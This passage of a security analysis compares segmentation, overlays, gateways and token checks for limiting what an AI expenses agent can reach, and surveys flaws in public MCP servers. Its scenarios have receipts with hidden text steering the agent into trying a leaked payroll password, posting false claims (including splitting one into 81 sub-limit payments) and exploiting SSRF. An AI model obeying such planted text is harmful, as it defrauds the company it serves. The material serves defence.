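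The difference matters when an intruder steals a credential or takes over a machine. An intruder who copies the expenses agent's key to another machine can use it to reach the agent's three services over the overlay, unless the policy also checks the machine. A copied label is useless to somebody who can't deploy workloads on the network, but an intruder who takes over the agent's machine gets everything the label allows without stealing a key. Rules based on a process's cryptographic identity fall in between, because the program must match a known identity but the check happens on the same machine as the program.

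### Getting from large zones to small ones

CISA advises organisations to segment one application or environment at a time. For each one, they find out what it depends on and what depends on it, select a policy, then test and deploy it. Testing can start in a permissive mode, in which the filter logs forbidden connections without blocking them, so the team can find forgotten dependencies before they cause an outage. CISA suggests that beginners may want to start with whatever is easiest to move and leave critical systems until they have more experience. It also expects most organisations to combine several products and manage the policies centrally where possible. Finer segments limit lateral movement better, but their policies are harder to write and maintain.

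Many organisations have not fully segmented their networks. *Why network segmentation projects fail* (Dube, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only a third of respondents had fully implemented both large zones and microsegments. The newsletter Resilient Cyber likewise describes large organisations that still have flat networks as they adopt their first AI agents. Dube, who works at Cisco, a seller of segmentation products, surveyed 400 US practitioners with experience of failed projects and asked how far they agreed, on a scale of 1 to 5, that each of 12 factors had contributed. Fear of outages or disruption had the highest average, 4.2. Complexity, poor knowledge of the organisation's own systems, unknown traffic flows, manual work and immature tools each averaged 4.1, and general management problems scored 3.8 to 4.1. Respondents blamed nearly everything, so the ranking means little.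 The survey also covers only failed projects, so it can't show how common failure is.

### Why supporters want a filter in the network

A filter restricts a compromised workload whatever credentials it holds. Suppose an employee's expense claim accidentally includes a file containing the payroll administrator's password. Hidden instructions in a receipt could lead the agent to try the password, and the payroll server would accept it. If a filter blocks all connections from the agent's machine to that server, the agent can't reach it to try the password. An overlay might not help if the leaked file contained a private key with permission to dial payroll, because the controller would approve a connection for whoever held the key.

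Network segmentation limits which tools an agent can reach only if the agent can't change the filter. An agent with administrator rights on its machine may be able to switch off the firewall there, so the company needs a second filter in the network, in the software that hosts the virtual machine, or at the destination. CISA recommends that organisations work out how an attacker could bypass each kind of segmentation, and at least monitor any route they can't block.

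The tool server also needs no changes. It can keep listening on its usual port, without an overlay's development kit or a tunneler. This is useful for the many tool servers that, as Zhou and colleagues found, have no authentication. A filter in front of such a server blocks every caller not listed in its rules, but the callers it admits can still use every tool without logging in.

Some systems, such as old databases, can't run new software, including an overlay's. For these, Rose and colleagues describe a gateway at the edge of a group of resources, but acknowledge that callers who get through may see resources they have no right to use. CISA recommends network-based segmentation for industrial and legacy devices that can't run enforcement software, and points out that these devices often have few defences of their own. An overlay can serve such a system through a tunneler on another machine,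 but a port stays open on the local network, so the company still needs a filter to guard it.

Supporters also value segmentation because it can fail independently of the identity system. If an administrator mistakenly gives the agent permission to connect to payroll, or an attacker takes over the controller, a separately managed firewall still blocks the connection.

The argument for segmentation as a second line of defence is strongest for the simplest filters. A subnet firewall works from a fixed list of addresses and needs no identity service. Microsegmentation, as NIST and CISA describe it, depends on an identity service, so an attacker who corrupts the company's identity records may defeat both the segmentation and the overlay. The central manager that sends rules to every host is another single target. A company that already has an overlay may therefore get a better second line of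 defence from a few plain firewall rules than from another identity-based product, even though they are less precise.

### Measured effects on reach and attack paths

Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, offers a simple measure. Segmentedness is the share of all pairs of machines that policy forbids from communicating directly. For a network with *n* machines and *E* permitted pairs, it is:

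*S* = 1 − *E* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

A flat network scores 0, and a network in which no machine may contact another scores 1. In a network of *n* machines with score *S*, the average machine can directly reach (*n* − 1)(1 − *S*) others. A large network can therefore score high and still allow a lot of access. With 10,000 machines and a score of 0.99, the average machine can directly reach about 100 others.

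A company can estimate the score by testing random pairs of machines. Dube calculates that 97 pairs are enough to estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, however large the network is. But in a network of 10,000 machines, the estimate of how many machines each one can reach on average could then be off by as much as about 1,000. The score is also an average, so to find out what one agent can reach, the company has to test from that agent's machine.

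Basta and colleagues measured the effect of microsegmentation on the networks of a university and a care organisation. They worked out from the firewall rules which machines could connect, then compared this with a flat network, in which every machine could contact every other. They assumed the flat network rather than observing it, so the improvement they report is the largest the rules could have made. One of the four authors works for ditno, which sells microsegmentation.

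| Measure | University | Care organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 238 |
| Permitted connections, flat | 90,000 | 56,644 |
| Permitted connections, segmented | 4,045 | 3,007 |
| Fall in average direct reach | 95.5% | 94.7% |
| Average shortest route, in hops (flat = 1) | 2.14 | 2.17 |
| Fall in transitive reach | 5.6% | 27.3% |

After segmentation, the average machine at either organisation could connect directly to about 13 others. Transitive reach also counts the machines an intruder could reach indirectly, by taking over one of those 13, then one that it is allowed to contact, and so on. By this measure, segmentation achieved little at the university, where 94.4% of pairs of machines still had a route between them. The main reason was shared services such as the login directory, backups and DNS, which connect to much of the network. The university had more of these than the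 care organisation.

Transitive reach is a pessimistic measure because it assumes that the intruder can take over every machine on the way. For the university, Basta and colleagues also combined the firewall rules with a scan for known vulnerabilities to work out which attacks were feasible. With segmentation, the number of shortest attack paths fell from about 1.6 million to 3,455, and their average length doubled from five steps to ten. But the easiest attacks still took only two steps, and their number fell by about a quarter, from 359 to 265. The estimated risk of compromise fell by 20% on average. For one machine, it fell from 0.8 to 0.64, since its four vulnerabilities remained and the intruder had lost only some of the routes to them.

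These results are calculations from rules and scans, and nobody attacked either network. Dube's review includes an experiment in which firewalls between zones reduced successful lateral movement during a simulated attack. The experiment compared only a flat network with a segmented one, so it can't show how much a company gains from making its zones smaller.

Some connections are also more useful to an attacker than others. *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation* (2025) estimates how easily an attacker could move along each connection and multiplies these estimates along multi-step routes. The resulting score fell when the network restricted remote desktop and SSH, which an intruder can use to move from one machine to another. Few agents need either service to call a tool, so a company that can't yet write exact rules for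 an agent could start by blocking both.

### Akamai's argument about agents

Abrams is a product marketing manager at Akamai, which sells a microsegmentation product called Guardicore Segmentation. The argument starts from a test in a guide that Anthropic announced in *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which is whether a control makes an attack impossible or only tedious. An automated attacker can keep trying indefinitely, and each attempt costs almost nothing. Rate limits, unusual port numbers and extra network hops will therefore only delay it, but it can't use a path that doesn't exist.

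Abrams adds that a hijacked agent is already inside the company's outer firewall, where its traffic looks legitimate. Security software on its machine may also find nothing wrong, because the agent runs approved programs with valid credentials. Only a boundary between the agent and the services it doesn't need will stop it from reaching them. This is a good argument for segmentation inside the network, and it does not depend on Akamai's product.

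The university's measurements, however, weaken the claim of impossibility. Segmentation there removed most direct paths, but an intruder could still get between most pairs of machines by going through others. In those cases segmentation had added hops, and Abrams counts extra hops among the controls that will fail. AppGate's *Impossible, Not Tedious* uses the same test to promote the company's own access product, and lists coarse segmentation and broad internal trust zones among the tedious controls. The two vendors disagree about what to buy, but neither argues that large zones are sufficient for agents.

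Abrams also recommends segmentation against tool chaining, in which an attacker gets an agent to combine two permitted tools, for instance by reading customer records with one and emailing them out with the other. Abrams proposes isolating the environments where the tools run, and keeping those that can send data out of the company away from those that store it. A filter between the two tools would stop the email server from querying the customer database directly, but it wouldn't stop this attack, because the agent reads the records through one permitted connection and sends them through another. Abrams calls process-level rules a "silver bullet" for such threats, but the same approved process makes both calls. To prevent this, the company would have to take one of the tools away from the agent, or divide the work between two agents that can't pass data to each other.

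### The expenses agent behind filters

If the company puts a firewall around each subnet and blocks all traffic between them, the expenses agent can reach 12 internal services instead of 60. But other programs will need some connections between subnets, and a rule that allows one for the agent's whole subnet would extend the agent's reach too.

Microsegmentation reduces the number to three. The company gives the agent an outbound policy that permits connections to the receipt store, the staff directory and the ledger, each on one port, and denies everything else inside the network. The policy must also let the agent query a DNS server and reach its two services on the public internet. The other 57 services need no changes, because the filter acts on the agent's own traffic.

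Protecting the ledger requires a separate inbound policy that admits only the expenses agent and the few other programs that use the ledger. An intruder on a colleague's laptop then can't connect to the ledger, as with the overlay.

The agent's transitive reach may still extend well beyond the three tool servers. A staff directory often exchanges data with the company's login system, one of the highly connected services that kept so many routes open at the university. If the directory's tool server has a flaw that lets callers run commands, an attacker who controls the agent could take over the server and then reach anything the server is allowed to contact. The company can limit that reach by writing outbound policies for the three tool servers as well, starting with the directory.

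## The case for checking identity after connection

An overlay or a network filter can allow or block the expenses agent's connection to the ledger, but once the connection is open, neither can stop the agent from deleting an entry it only needed to read. Supporters of post-connection checking would make the main access decision after the agent connects, in the tool server or in a gateway in front of it.

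### Mutual TLS and identity-aware proxies

Under mutual TLS, each program has a private key and a certificate. An authority that the company trusts signs the certificate, which names the owner of the matching public key. During the handshake, the expenses agent's software sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign the messages exchanged so far. The ledger verifies both the authority's signature and the agent's, so a copied certificate is useless without the key. It then checks whether its policy allows the name in the certificate. Companies with many services often leave this work to a small proxy beside each one, which is called a service mesh.

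The check applies to the whole connection and happens before the agent names a tool. Like an overlay's dial policy, it determines whether a particular identity may use a particular service. The certificate identifies only the program, so the ledger can't use it to determine which employee the agent is working for.

An identity-aware proxy sits in front of a web service, ends the TLS connection and reads each HTTP request. It checks the caller's identity with the company's identity provider, the system that handles logins, and forwards only the requests that its policy allows. The service behind it needs no changes. These proxies traditionally decide what to allow by web address, which doesn't help much with MCP, because a remote tool server receives every message at the same address.

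Valenzuela, of the security company Arctic Wolf, argues in *The Agent Identity Problem* for a proxy that authorises each action. When a company deploys an agent, it lists the actions the agent's job requires, and the proxy blocks all others. In Valenzuela's example, an agent that summarises documents finds hidden text telling it to post its credentials to an outside web address. The agent still has a valid identity, a trusted device and a normal network address, so a check of those alone would let the request through. The proxy blocks the request because posting credentials is not on the list. However, the proxy can block only requests that pass through it, so it cannot stop an agent that opens its own connection to the outside address.

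### Access tokens at the tool server

With access tokens, the tool server itself decides which calls to allow. *Enterprise Identity Integration for AI-Assisted Developer Services* (Chinthareddy, 2025) describes a prototype for programmers who use an AI assistant in their code editor. The programmer logs in through a browser once per session, and the editor attaches the resulting token to later calls. A developer's token permits documentation searches, code searches and build system queries, while a contractor's permits only documentation searches.

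In one prototype under normal network conditions, checking a token took about 5 milliseconds, or 25 to 35 when the server first had to fetch the identity provider's public keys. A complete tool call took 90 to 120 milliseconds. These figures suggest that the delay is a poor reason to leave the check out. Registering the client with the identity provider caused more trouble than the delay did.

A token should work at only one server. Under the Model Context Protocol specification, the client names the tool server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token issued for another server. The server also must not pass a caller's token to other services. Without these rules, an intruder who took over the receipt store could collect the tokens that agents send it and use them at the ledger.

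The specification also lets a server use a call's arguments to work out which permissions the call needs. The ledger could require one scope for an ordinary claim and a second for a very large one. After a refusal, clients acting for a user should request a new token with the missing scope, while those acting on their own behalf may give up. If the authorisation server grants such requests automatically, the refusal only delays the agent.

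Scopes are usually broad. AuthZed, which sells authorisation software, points out that they describe what an agent can do in general and can't limit access to individual resources. For example, a scope for reading the ledger normally covers every employee's claims, so the ledger needs its own rules to restrict the agent to the claims of the employee it is working for.

### MCP gateways

An MCP gateway receives calls to several tool servers at one address. It checks the token, reads the tool's name and arguments, applies the company's rules and forwards the calls it allows. *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026), from the data company Snowflake, contrasts this with an ordinary API gateway, which checks only whether a client may use a given web address.

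*MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?* (Posta, 2026), a post on the project blog of the gateway agentgateway, describes access rules that can combine the tool's name, its arguments and the claims in the caller's token, which are statements about the caller signed by the token's issuer. One sample rule lets anyone call a harmless test tool, and another lets only one named user call a second tool.

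The gateway can also edit the list of tools that the model receives. Posta notes that a user with permission for two tools out of 100 would otherwise see all of them, and the model would waste calls on the other 98. If a client calls a forbidden tool anyway, agentgateway replies that the tool is unknown, so somebody probing the server doesn't learn that the tool exists. It sends this reply as an ordinary MCP error, which lets the agent try another tool, because clients often treat an HTTP 403 as a failed connection and disconnect.

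Some gateways also manage credentials. Red Hat (2025) describes one that exchanges a caller's broad token for a narrow one meant for a single tool server. For servers that don't support OAuth, the standard behind these tokens, the gateway retrieves a key from a vault. Snowflake recommends that the gateway add credentials to each call so that the agent never has them. Hidden instructions then can't make the agent reveal them. But an intruder who takes over the gateway may be able to use the credentials for every tool behind it.

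Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a gateway whose rules are written in a policy language called Cedar. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* includes a sample rule that lets a user named John process refunds of less than $500. According to AWS, the gateway denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any that permit it. One rule forbidding every agent to delete ledger entries therefore holds whatever permissions other people add later, whereas later additions can loosen the restrictions of a Kubernetes network policy.

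### A read and a write on one connection

The company could put a gateway in front of the receipt store, the staff directory and the ledger, and write rules like the one for refunds. The expenses agent may call the ledger's `get_claim` tool for any claim, and `post_claim` for amounts under 500 euros. No rule permits it to call `delete_entry`. A session could run like this:

1. The agent's client opens a TCP and TLS connection to the gateway and requests the list of tools, attaching its token. The gateway confirms that the token is genuine, current and meant for this gateway. It returns the list without `delete_entry`.
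2. The client calls `get_claim` for claim 1182. The gateway finds a rule that permits this, exchanges the token for one that only the ledger accepts, and forwards the call. The ledger checks the new token and returns the claim.
3. Hidden text in a receipt leads the model to request a payment of 40,000 euros. The client sends a `post_claim` call over the same connection with the same token.
4. The gateway finds the rule for `post_claim`, but the amount is over its limit. No other rule permits the call, so the gateway returns an error and sends nothing to the ledger.
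5. The connection stays open, and the agent can continue with the next receipt.

The gateway can treat the two calls differently because, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, every request includes the operation and the caller's identity. A policy engine can evaluate each request without using information from earlier ones.

That also means a rule of this kind doesn't account for earlier calls. A hijacked agent could claim the 40,000 euros in 81 payments of just under 500 unless another rule limits the total. An error message that gives the limit helps an honest agent pass a large claim to a person for approval, but a hijacked agent can also learn from it how large each false claim can be.

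### Why supporters want to judge each call

To let an agent read a record but not delete it, a control must check which tool the agent is calling, with what arguments and for whom. The permitted read and the refused payment would have looked the same to a firewall or an overlay router, as encrypted traffic between two machines on an open connection. NHIMG, summarising an article by a gateway vendor, gives the example of an agent that may call `customer.fetch` but not `customer.delete`, and notes that generic gateways usually can't make this distinction either.

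Tigera, a network vendor, acknowledges in *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* that equipment unable to parse MCP messages was "simply blind" to the tool being called. Posta notes that a server can now have individual arguments copied into HTTP headers, as the tool's name already is. But TLS encrypts those headers, so a device has to terminate the TLS connection to read them. If it then refuses calls by tool name, it is working as a gateway.

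A company can get part of this precision from the network. If it splits the ledger into two tool servers, one for reading and one for posting, a filter or a dial policy can restrict an agent to the first. This would suit an agent that only writes reports. But the expenses agent needs both servers, and the split does not limit the size of its claims.

The same agent may also handle claims for two employees within a minute. Both calls come from the same machine with the same certificate, but each can carry a token the agent obtained on behalf of a different employee, so the ledger can show each person only their own records. OpenAI tells security teams to verify whom an agent is acting for. Snowflake would limit the agent to that user's permissions, rather than those of whoever set up the integration. Neither is possible if all the company's agents share one login.

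How well these rules work also depends on the tools. Resilient Cyber recommends giving an agent a query tool with fixed parameters instead of letting it write its own SQL. A gateway can easily compare an `amount` field with 500. If the ledger's only tool accepts any SQL command, reading and deleting go through the same tool, and the gateway has to work out what each command does before it can apply a rule.

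### Anthropic's guide to zero trust for agents

Anthropic announced its guide on 27 May 2026. The guide describes three tiers of controls, for companies with different levels of experience and risk tolerance, and eight phases for putting the controls in place. In the announcement, Anthropic acknowledges that traditional access controls won't prevent agents from misusing permissions they legitimately have.

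According to Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), Anthropic's guide makes identity-based isolation the primary boundary around an agent and treats network segmentation as only a backstop. An attacker who reaches a network boundary will get through it if the services on the other side accept any caller. Each service should therefore accept connections only from callers named in its own policy. Pomerium sells an identity-aware proxy, so it has a commercial interest in this advice.

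In Pomerium's summary, the first tier already requires cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens and a default of refusing access. The guide no longer accepts static API keys, even for small deployments, because an attacker with AI help will soon find them. Mutual TLS and a separate sandbox for each agent come in the second tier. The third adds keys held in hardware and a fresh authorisation decision for every action. (Pomerium calls the tiers Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, while Anthropic's announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized.)

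The argument against relying on segmentation is strong for large zones, where one permitted connection can give access to a group of services that accept any caller. It is weaker for microsegmentation, because a filter that admits only the expenses agent to the ledger also specifies which caller is permitted.

The guide's preference for identity also leaves open whether the check should come before or after the connection. OpenZiti's hosting software can run inside the ledger and admit only callers the controller has approved, which is also isolation by identity at the receiving service. AppGate claims to meet the same requirement with an authenticate-before-connect product. Only the third tier clearly calls for checks after connection, because a control must inspect each action to authorise it.

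### Impossible or only tedious

The guide is also the source of the test that Abrams applied to segmentation, which is whether a control makes an attack impossible or only tedious. In *Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Sets the Right Test*, Hardt (2026) writes that cryptographic identity, credentials that an intruder can't steal, and network paths that don't exist all pass. Text-message login codes fail, as do the rate limits and extra hops that Abrams also dismissed. When in doubt, a company should choose a control that removes a capability over one that slows its use.

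AppGate claims to pass with authenticate-before-connect, and Abrams claims to pass with microsegmentation. Both products can remove the expenses agent's path to payroll, so each passes for that attack. Neither prevents a false claim at the ledger, which the agent is allowed to reach. AppGate accepts that checking an agent's inputs and outputs is outside its product's scope.

Post-connection checks have the same difficulty. Hardt argues that short-lived tokens, the guide's own baseline, fail the test because anyone who holds one can use it. Shortening a token's life only gives a thief less time to use it. The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance (2026) likewise warns that requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server. Hardt proposes that the agent sign each request with a private key that never leaves its machine. Hardt edited the OAuth 2.0 standard and now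 promotes AAuth, a protocol built on such signatures.

If the agent's key can't be exported, an intruder can't take the credential and use it elsewhere. But an intruder who controls the agent's machine can still use the key there to sign requests, and an agent that follows hidden instructions will sign the resulting requests itself.

Hardt also thinks the guide authorises the wrong thing. In Hardt's reading, it authorises an agent to use a tool and only screens the arguments for errors and attacks. Hardt would authorise the arguments themselves, for example by allowing an agent to pay one named payee up to $3,000, once, before Friday. AWS's refund rule partly does this by limiting the amount, but it is a standing permission that John can use repeatedly.

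Whether a control passes the test depends on the attack. The gateway's 500-euro limit makes a single claim for 40,000 euros impossible, but stealing the same sum in 81 smaller claims is only tedious. Even the single large claim is impossible only if the software enforcing the limit has no exploitable flaw. A control that only makes an attack tedious may still be worth having if somebody reads the logs, because 81 claims are easier to notice than one.

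### Schwartz's objection to relying on a gateway

Michael Schwartz, the founder of the identity company Gluu, objects to treating the gateway as the place where a company enforces zero trust. Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through* reports Schwartz's talk at the MCP Dev Summit 2026 in New York. If the gateway makes all the decisions, Schwartz argued, the company must be trusting all the traffic beyond it, which zero trust is supposed to avoid. A firewall around an office network has the same weakness, since anyone who gets past it faces no further checks.

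At the company with the expenses agent, the ledger might accept every call on the assumption that the gateway has checked it. An intruder on a colleague's laptop could then bypass the gateway and post claims directly to the ledger. The company could prevent this with a filter that lets only the gateway connect to the ledger, but an intruder who took over the gateway would still have full access.

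In the slides *Golem to Murderbot*, Schwartz (2026) proposes putting a policy engine in every service and managing the policies centrally. A policy engine is a program that decides whether each request is allowed. Schwartz has a commercial interest in this approach because Gluu develops an open-source policy engine, Cedarling, and offers the infrastructure that connects many of them.

Cerbos, another company that makes a policy engine, adds in *What is an MCP gateway?* that a tool server usually fetches its data from somewhere else. The gateway might approve a request for claim 1182, and the ledger's tool might then, because of a bug, query the database for every claim in the department. The gateway has already made its decision by then, but a check at the database could still refuse the larger query.

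The objection applies only to designs where the gateway does all the checking. A server that follows MCP's authorisation rules must check tokens itself, as the ledger did in the example above. Schwartz's proposal goes further, because a valid token doesn't show that a particular request is allowed.

Putting an engine in each of the company's 60 services would be a lot of work, though. Some old systems can't run one, and Schwartz acknowledges that each engine would produce its own logs for people to interpret. The engines also need reliable information about who started a request, and Schwartz's slides list delegation, in which one program acts on another's authority, as an unsolved problem. A database may have a precise policy about which employees can see a claim, but it can't apply that policy if the request identifies only the ledger as its source.

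### The cost of letting callers connect first

Any service that checks identity after connection has to process messages from callers it hasn't yet identified. NetFoundry (2026) says it is increasingly risky to assume that a company can safely let callers reach a service before checking their identity and whether policy allows them access. NetFoundry sells products that check identity before connection, but the exposure exists regardless of its commercial interest, because it comes from connecting callers before identifying them.

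Mutual TLS exposes less of the server's software than token checks do, because it rejects clients without a trusted certificate before the HTTP code runs. Schwartz's policy engines don't reduce this exposure, because they evaluate a request only after the server has read it.

If each of the 60 services checks its own callers, an intruder anywhere on the flat network can probe all 60 for flaws, and a developer who leaves out the check exposes that tool. If a gateway sat in front of all 60 and filters blocked every other route to them, an unauthenticated caller could attack only the gateway. An overlay's controller and routers achieve something similar, but a gateway that interprets tool calls is larger and more complicated than a server that reads only single-packet authorization requests.

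The gateway also doesn't control connections that bypass it, so the company still needs a filter on the agent's own traffic, as it does with an overlay. Otherwise, the agent's machine can connect directly to any of the 60 services and exploit a flaw in one of them without a valid token.

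## Does hiding a tool server make it safer?

An overlay stops strangers from probing a tool server for flaws, but those flaws remain exposed to every caller it lets through. How much hiding a tool server helps therefore depends on which flaws real tool servers have and who can exploit them.

### Flaws in live tool servers

Zhou and colleagues' May 2026 survey of public MCP servers also includes detailed figures on login flaws. The servers came from 28,715 candidates listed by two search engines, FOFA and Shodan. Among those that required authentication, 2,312 used a fixed token or API key and 2,428 used OAuth.

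The researchers then looked for flaws in the OAuth logins. They could test at scale only servers that let a new client register itself automatically, a feature 1,118 servers advertised. They removed duplicates, servers that failed during testing, 316 with strict enterprise access controls and some others, which left 119. All 119 had at least one flaw. Because of how the researchers chose them, these servers can't represent all OAuth servers or tool servers in general.

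In an OAuth login, the user approves access in a browser. The authorisation server then sends the browser to the client's return address with a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. A safeguard called PKCE makes the client prove during the exchange that it started the login.

| Flaw | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
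| PKCE is optional, or a weak version is accepted | 81 |
| The consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 |
| The login accepts a return address that the client never registered | 28 |
| The login accepts a client that never registered | 12 |
| PKCE protects the login to the tool server, but not the tool server's login to the service behind it | 12 |
| An attacker can alter a return address carried inside the login request | 7 |
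| A one-time code works more than once | 6 |
| The login request has no unpredictable value to prevent forgery | 3 |

Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws, although their counts by type add up to 335. Most of these flaws help an attacker who has persuaded a user to follow a misleading link. The attacker obtains the user's code or token and can then act through the tool server as that user. One affected server gave access to an application's error reports, and another let callers edit the documents in a company's workspace.

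*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested the tools themselves, whereas Zhou and colleagues examined logins. Padilla confirmed 640 public MCP servers in July 2026 and ran automated tests on 414 of them. The tests flagged possible command injection on 38 servers and possible server-side request forgery (SSRF) on 29. In SSRF, a caller gets the server to send requests to places the caller can't reach. Padilla has not yet measured how often the tests are wrong, so these counts are rough. After checking the strongest results by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers. In one, a document search tool passed the caller's text straight into a database query. In another, a tool for fetching web pages could also contact the cloud provider's internal service that issues credentials.

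Padilla's best-known figure is that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key. Padilla counted servers that required no credential at all in only one scan, and found 106 out of 464 (23%). That is well below the 40.55% that Zhou and colleagues found, but the two projects used different sources to find servers.

### Which of these flaws hiding would neutralise

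Hiding would help most with servers that have no authentication. The customer-records system that Zhou and colleagues found was meant to be internal, but its owner had left it open by mistake. The same mistake would not have let strangers read the records if the system had been on an overlay or behind a firewall that refused inbound connections.

Hiding a tool server would also stop most outsiders from using the OAuth flaws. An outsider normally has to contact the authorisation server to register a client or exchange a stolen code, and then contact the tool server to use the token. If the company hides both servers, the outsider can do neither. If it hides only the tool server, the outsider may still get a token but cannot use it. The consent-page flaw is a partial exception because it can send the code to a malicious program on the user's own machine, and the overlay may already admit that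 machine.

Padilla's injection and SSRF flaws are different because they are in the tools themselves, so any caller with permission to use a flawed tool can exploit them. Suppose the receipt store, which the expenses agent is allowed to reach, offers a tool that fetches images from web addresses and has the SSRF flaw described above. Hidden text in a receipt could lead the agent to ask the tool to fetch an internal address instead of an image, and the overlay would carry that request like any other.

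Hiding the receipt store means only a few callers can attempt this, instead of everyone on the network. That would be a large improvement for ordinary software. It is a smaller one when a caller is an agent that reads text from strangers, because a stranger who can't connect to the tool may still be able to influence an agent that can. The developer still has to fix the tool itself. For the page-fetching tool, the fix was a list of approved domains.

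A server without authentication is still a problem behind an overlay, as it is behind a filter. On the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands and required no credentials. If a company hid a server with one of these tools, a hijacked agent with a path to it could still run commands on the machine.

### How quickly attackers use a new flaw

Nginx UI, a web interface for managing web servers, had an MCP endpoint that let callers control those servers without logging in. According to the security company Rapid7 (2026), a researcher reported the flaw in early March 2026 and the developers released a fix on 15 March. On 13 April, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future reported that attackers were exploiting the flaw. Nginx UI had an address list that could have kept strangers out, but its default setting admitted everyone.

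Users also had trouble finding out which version was safe to install. The researcher gave 2.3.4 as the first fixed version, while the official vulnerability record listed 2.3.5 as still affected. Rapid7 advised installing 2.3.6 and limiting network access to the people who needed it. A company that had already limited access would have had more time to work out which version it needed.

Attackers were faster with Langflow, an open-source program for building agents. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that honeypots, decoy machines that the security company Sysdig runs to observe attacks, recorded the first attempt within 20 hours of the vulnerability's disclosure and data theft within 25 hours.

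These cases are faster than average. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) examined 495 vulnerabilities whose first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited vulnerabilities.

- For 23.43% of them, exploitation had begun by the day the vulnerability's official record appeared. In 2025, the figure was 28.93%.
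- The median time from that record to evidence of exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.
- About 200 vulnerabilities were exploited within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 and 196 in the two previous years.

Google's figures look more alarming, but they are averages, which are more sensitive than medians to extreme cases. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time to exploit a vulnerability was 63 days in 2018 and has since become negative. The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks* puts it at minus seven days, so attackers are on average a week ahead of the patch. A few flaws that attackers used in secret for months can lower such an average considerably. IT Brief New Zealand gives an example from the security company Qualys, in which attackers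 had exploited a Windows flaw 182 days before its disclosure.

Qualys classed only 357 of the 48,172 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025 (0.74%) as both remotely exploitable and actively weaponised, according to SecurityBrief UK. Garrity also found no surge in early exploitation to match the growth in disclosures. This weakens the argument by the Cloud Security Alliance and others that AI has already left defenders only minutes to respond. However, Garrity's data ends in June 2026, and evidence of exploitation often appears months later.

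Companies are slow to patch even the flaws that attackers are known to use. Paubox reports that they fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of exploited flaws in 2025, and that the median time to do so was 43 days. Tenable attributes the 26% figure to Verizon's annual breach report. Until a flaw is patched, a server is much safer if strangers can't reach it. Hiding the server also helps against flaws that only the attacker knows about, which have no patch yet.

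US government policy reflects this. On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that tells federal agencies which flaws to fix first, based on four criteria. One is whether the affected system is publicly exposed. CyberScoop reports that agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four. An agency that takes a system off the public internet can therefore expect a later deadline for the same flaw.

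### When the entry point has the flaw

An access broker, such as a VPN, a zero trust access service or an SDP controller, decides who may connect to hidden services. Strangers can contact the broker itself, and if its check doesn't work properly, they can get in.

This happened in May 2026 with GlobalProtect, Palo Alto Networks' VPN. The company's *CVE-2026-0257 PAN-OS* describes flaws that let an attacker establish a VPN connection without authorisation. The flaws affected only customers with certain login-cookie and certificate settings, including some on its cloud service, Prisma Access.

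Palo Alto Networks published the advisory on 13 May. Rapid7 (2026) investigated its customers' systems and found that attackers were using the flaw by 17 May. In eight out of ten affected customers, the VPN accepted the attacker's false login but no full connection followed. In the others, the attacker gained access to the internal network, but Rapid7 saw no sign that the attacker had moved on to other machines. Palo Alto Networks first rated the flaw 4.7 out of 10 and raised the rating to 7.8 on 29 May. A company that patched in order of severity could easily have left its VPN until after the attacks began.

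Researchers found similar problems in products sold as zero trust access. FortiGuard Labs' *Multiple ZTNA Products Authentication Bypass* summarises a seven-month investigation by David Cash and Richard Warren into Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point's Perimeter 81. FortiGuard Labs belongs to Fortinet, which competes with all three. Zscaler's login service did not properly verify the signatures on statements about who a user was, so an attacker could forge such a statement. WA SOC's *Zscaler Critical Vulnerability* (2025), an advisory from the government of Western Australia, rates the flaw 9.6 out of 10 but says WA SOC had received no reports of attacks on the state's networks.

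One of Netskope's flaws let an attacker bypass the identity check at enrolment, and Perimeter 81 contained hard-coded credentials for a file-transfer service. According to SecPod, the flaws in the three products could have let an attacker impersonate users at several organisations and reach their internal resources. The GlobalProtect attacks show that criminals look for such flaws.

Brokers are also attractive targets. Garrity found that most makers of network edge devices, which include VPN appliances and firewalls, had newly exploited flaws in their products in the first half of 2026. These makers included Cisco, Palo Alto Networks, Check Point and Fortinet.

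GlobalProtect and Zscaler checked logins with ordinary web software that strangers could contact. A controller behind single-packet authorization would have ignored anyone without a valid key, so an attacker would have needed one to reach a flaw of this kind. This is a good reason to prefer single-packet authorization, but it doesn't show that products using it have fewer flaws, since researchers and criminals have had more reason to examine widely used products like GlobalProtect and Zscaler.

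### The "security through obscurity" objection

Critics sometimes dismiss hidden services as security through obscurity, meaning protection that lasts only until an attacker learns how the system is set up. The criticism is fair for some kinds of hiding, such as moving the tool server for a company's ledger to an unusual port. Anyone who learns the port number can connect, and a scanner sending 1,000 probes a second could try all 65,535 ports in about 66 seconds.

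Padilla's search shows that an unpredictable location gives little protection. MCP servers have no standard port, but Padilla found them through 11 public sources, including scan databases, software registries and certificate logs, which record the host names on newly issued certificates. Padilla searched these logs for names containing "mcp". Many servers also disappear quickly, but not quickly enough to rely on for protection. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical on 21 July, 32 were still there three days later, while the attackers who went after Langflow needed less than a day.

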